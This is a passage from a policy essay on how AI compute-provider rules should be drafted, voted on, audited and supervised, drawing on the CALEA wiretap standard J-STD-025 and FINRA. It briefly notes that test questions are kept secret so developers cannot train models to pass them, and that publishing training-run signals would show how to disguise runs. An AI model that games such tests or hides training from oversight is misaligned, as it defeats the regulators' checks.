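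Voting is harder to fix. Thomas would have member companies elect the industry directors instead of giving each company a seat, so that no firm could easily push through a rule that helped only itself. He also warns of voting blocs based on cross-ownership. A standards body could count linked companies as one voter, but Amazon and Google both have stakes in Anthropic, so a strict version of that rule would give the three competitors a single vote. A better rule might make members disclose their stakes and bar them from voting on any provision that would have a different effect on a company they partly own than on other companies. They could still vote on most technical questions, such as how to count operations.

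Thomas argues that rivalry among companies helps, because some company will always benefit from enforcing a particular rule against the others. That is plausible for enforcement but less so for drafting, where most providers and developers share an interest in narrow definitions.

### Testing the safeguards

Balanced voting would have changed the history of J-STD-025 more than any other reform. In 1997 first the police and then the companies had enough votes to get their way. If industry, government and outside groups had each held a third of the votes and a draft had needed two-thirds to pass, neither the police nor the companies could have decided the outcome alone. But the privacy groups could still have lost on location information, because industry and the police agreed on it. Requiring a majority within each group would have protected them but made another deadlock likely. Outside groups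 would also need funding to take part for years, as the European committee's membership suggests.

The same arithmetic applies to FINRA's board of 22, where the ten industry governors need two public governors to reach a majority. Thomas would keep an independent majority but require each new independent director to win majorities among both the industry directors and the sitting independents. With ten industry directors, five could block any candidate. This would keep out people industry doesn't respect, but also some it has good reason to fear.

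Publishing standards for free costs very little, since a fee on providers could replace the lost sales income, and it lets anyone check what the rule requires. The EU's highest court held in 2024 that the public interest can require free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. But some AI tests work only if they stay secret. Hassabis wants the regulator to hold back its test questions so that developers can't train their models to pass them. Likewise, a published list of the signs of a training run would show a customer how to disguise one. A standards body could publish what it tests for and the error rate it accepts, and let only the agency and auditors see the rest. Objectors would then have to trust the auditors on some details.

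Letting anyone file a petition protects people who have no seat on the committee. The privacy groups gained little from the FCC when they petitioned, but they were then able to go to court, where they won a useful ruling on packet data. Open petitions also cause delay and nuisance. A company could file a weak petition to keep a rival uncertain about its equipment, so an agency should be able to quickly dismiss any petition that does not identify a specific fault.

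Requiring an agency to find a standard deficient before intervening mainly prevents overreach. This protection is more important now because, according to Thomas, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency will be under political control. He says the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to force Anthropic to disable a newly released model, Fable 5, and lifted them after informal negotiations. If an agency had to identify a defect in a standard and defend its finding in court, it would be harder to use the standard to apply that kind of improvised pressure.

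The requirement also protects a standard that is too weak. After the court sent the punch list back in August 2000, the FCC took almost 20 months to explain its decision. An agency overseeing compute providers would have a harder task, because it would lack the baseline that telephone wiretaps provided. Unless Congress listed what providers must report, the requirement would mostly protect whoever wrote the first draft.

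A deadline only helps if missing it has consequences. When the European standards bodies missed theirs, the Commission proposed more time. CALEA set no deadline for the FCC to decide a petition, which may explain why it is unclear whether the agency ever ruled on J-STD-025-B. Under the SEC's rule, a late decision counts as approval, which pushes the agency to decide but rewards industry if the agency is short of staff. If a challenged standard instead lost its protection when the agency was late, the agency could defeat the standard by doing nothing. It is probably better to let the petitioner ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date.

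Missing a drafting deadline should have a different consequence. Thomas points out that the easiest thing for a private body to do is write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the body that writes standards for the electric grid to propose one on a particular matter, but by his account it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. He would let the supervising agency request a rule by a certain date and write its own if the response was inadequate. The FCC lacked this power. An agency might set a deadline no one can meet, so the legislature should require it to take public comments before making the request.

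Expiry dates suit AI better than they suited telephone switches, because a method of recognizing training runs may stop working within a few years. J-STD-025 was only an interim standard, but section 107 did not make the safe harbor expire with it. If protection ended on a fixed date, a minority could block the replacement and leave every provider exposed, which would give it considerable bargaining power. One remedy is to let the expired standard protect existing equipment, but not new equipment, for another year, giving the agency time to write a replacement.

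Independent audits address a problem that the other safeguards miss, which is that companies may not follow a good standard. Justice Department auditors found that neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many carriers complied with CALEA. For AI, Google proposes annual audits that would at first check only whether a company had followed its own published framework. The company could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. This is a reasonable start, but a company can pass such an audit by publishing a framework that requires little and following it.

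An audit of a compute provider could be more exact, because the auditor could check the provider's count against a job of known size. The expense would burden small providers most, and auditors would need access to confidential customer information. An auditor that depends on the company for repeat business may also be reluctant to fail it. Having the agency choose the auditor and publish a summary of the results would reduce that problem but make the process somewhat slower.

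### Who should hold the pen

The best argument for letting industry draft the rules is that the people who understand the machines work for the companies that own them. Thomas says a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could in theory let a government agency pay that much, collect fees from industry and skip the usual rulemaking delays, but says it has never given a regulator all of these freedoms. Congress has repeatedly given them to private bodies under supervision. TIA's engineers showed the value of technical knowledge in the dispute over packet data.

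Industry will influence the rules whether or not it writes them. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that technology companies already shape AI policy by lobbying out of public view, and that a supervised body would replace this with a formal process in which government and outsiders have a role. Agencies can also make private deals, as the FBI did with manufacturers. But a formal process is not enough if companies still control the outcome, since they also held the final vote on J-STD-025 in a formal process.

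The first reason to have an agency draft the rules is that the most important choices are matters of law and policy rather than technology. They include what counts as a training run, which companies must report it, and how much weight to give customers' privacy. Companies have no special knowledge of these questions and a large financial interest in the answers. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory, independent audits, because voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow.

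An agency is also easier to hold to account than a standards body, which can adopt a rule by vote without giving reasons. An agency has to publish its reasons, and a court can reject them, as one did with the FCC's in 2000. If an agency drafted the rules from the start, outsiders would not have to find and prove the faults in a finished industry document.

For compute providers, the conflict of interest strengthens the agency's case for writing the definitions. A company that trains models, rents machines to its competitors and owns part of a customer should not decide whose training runs are reported to the government. But an agency that wrote the formula for counting operations without the providers' engineers could easily get it wrong, and every report would repeat the mistake. Congress could have the agency write the definitions and let a standards body draft the formula and the report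 format, subject to the agency's approval. Some figures in the formula, such as the assumed speed of a chip, can determine whether a provider has to report, so the agency should check those itself.
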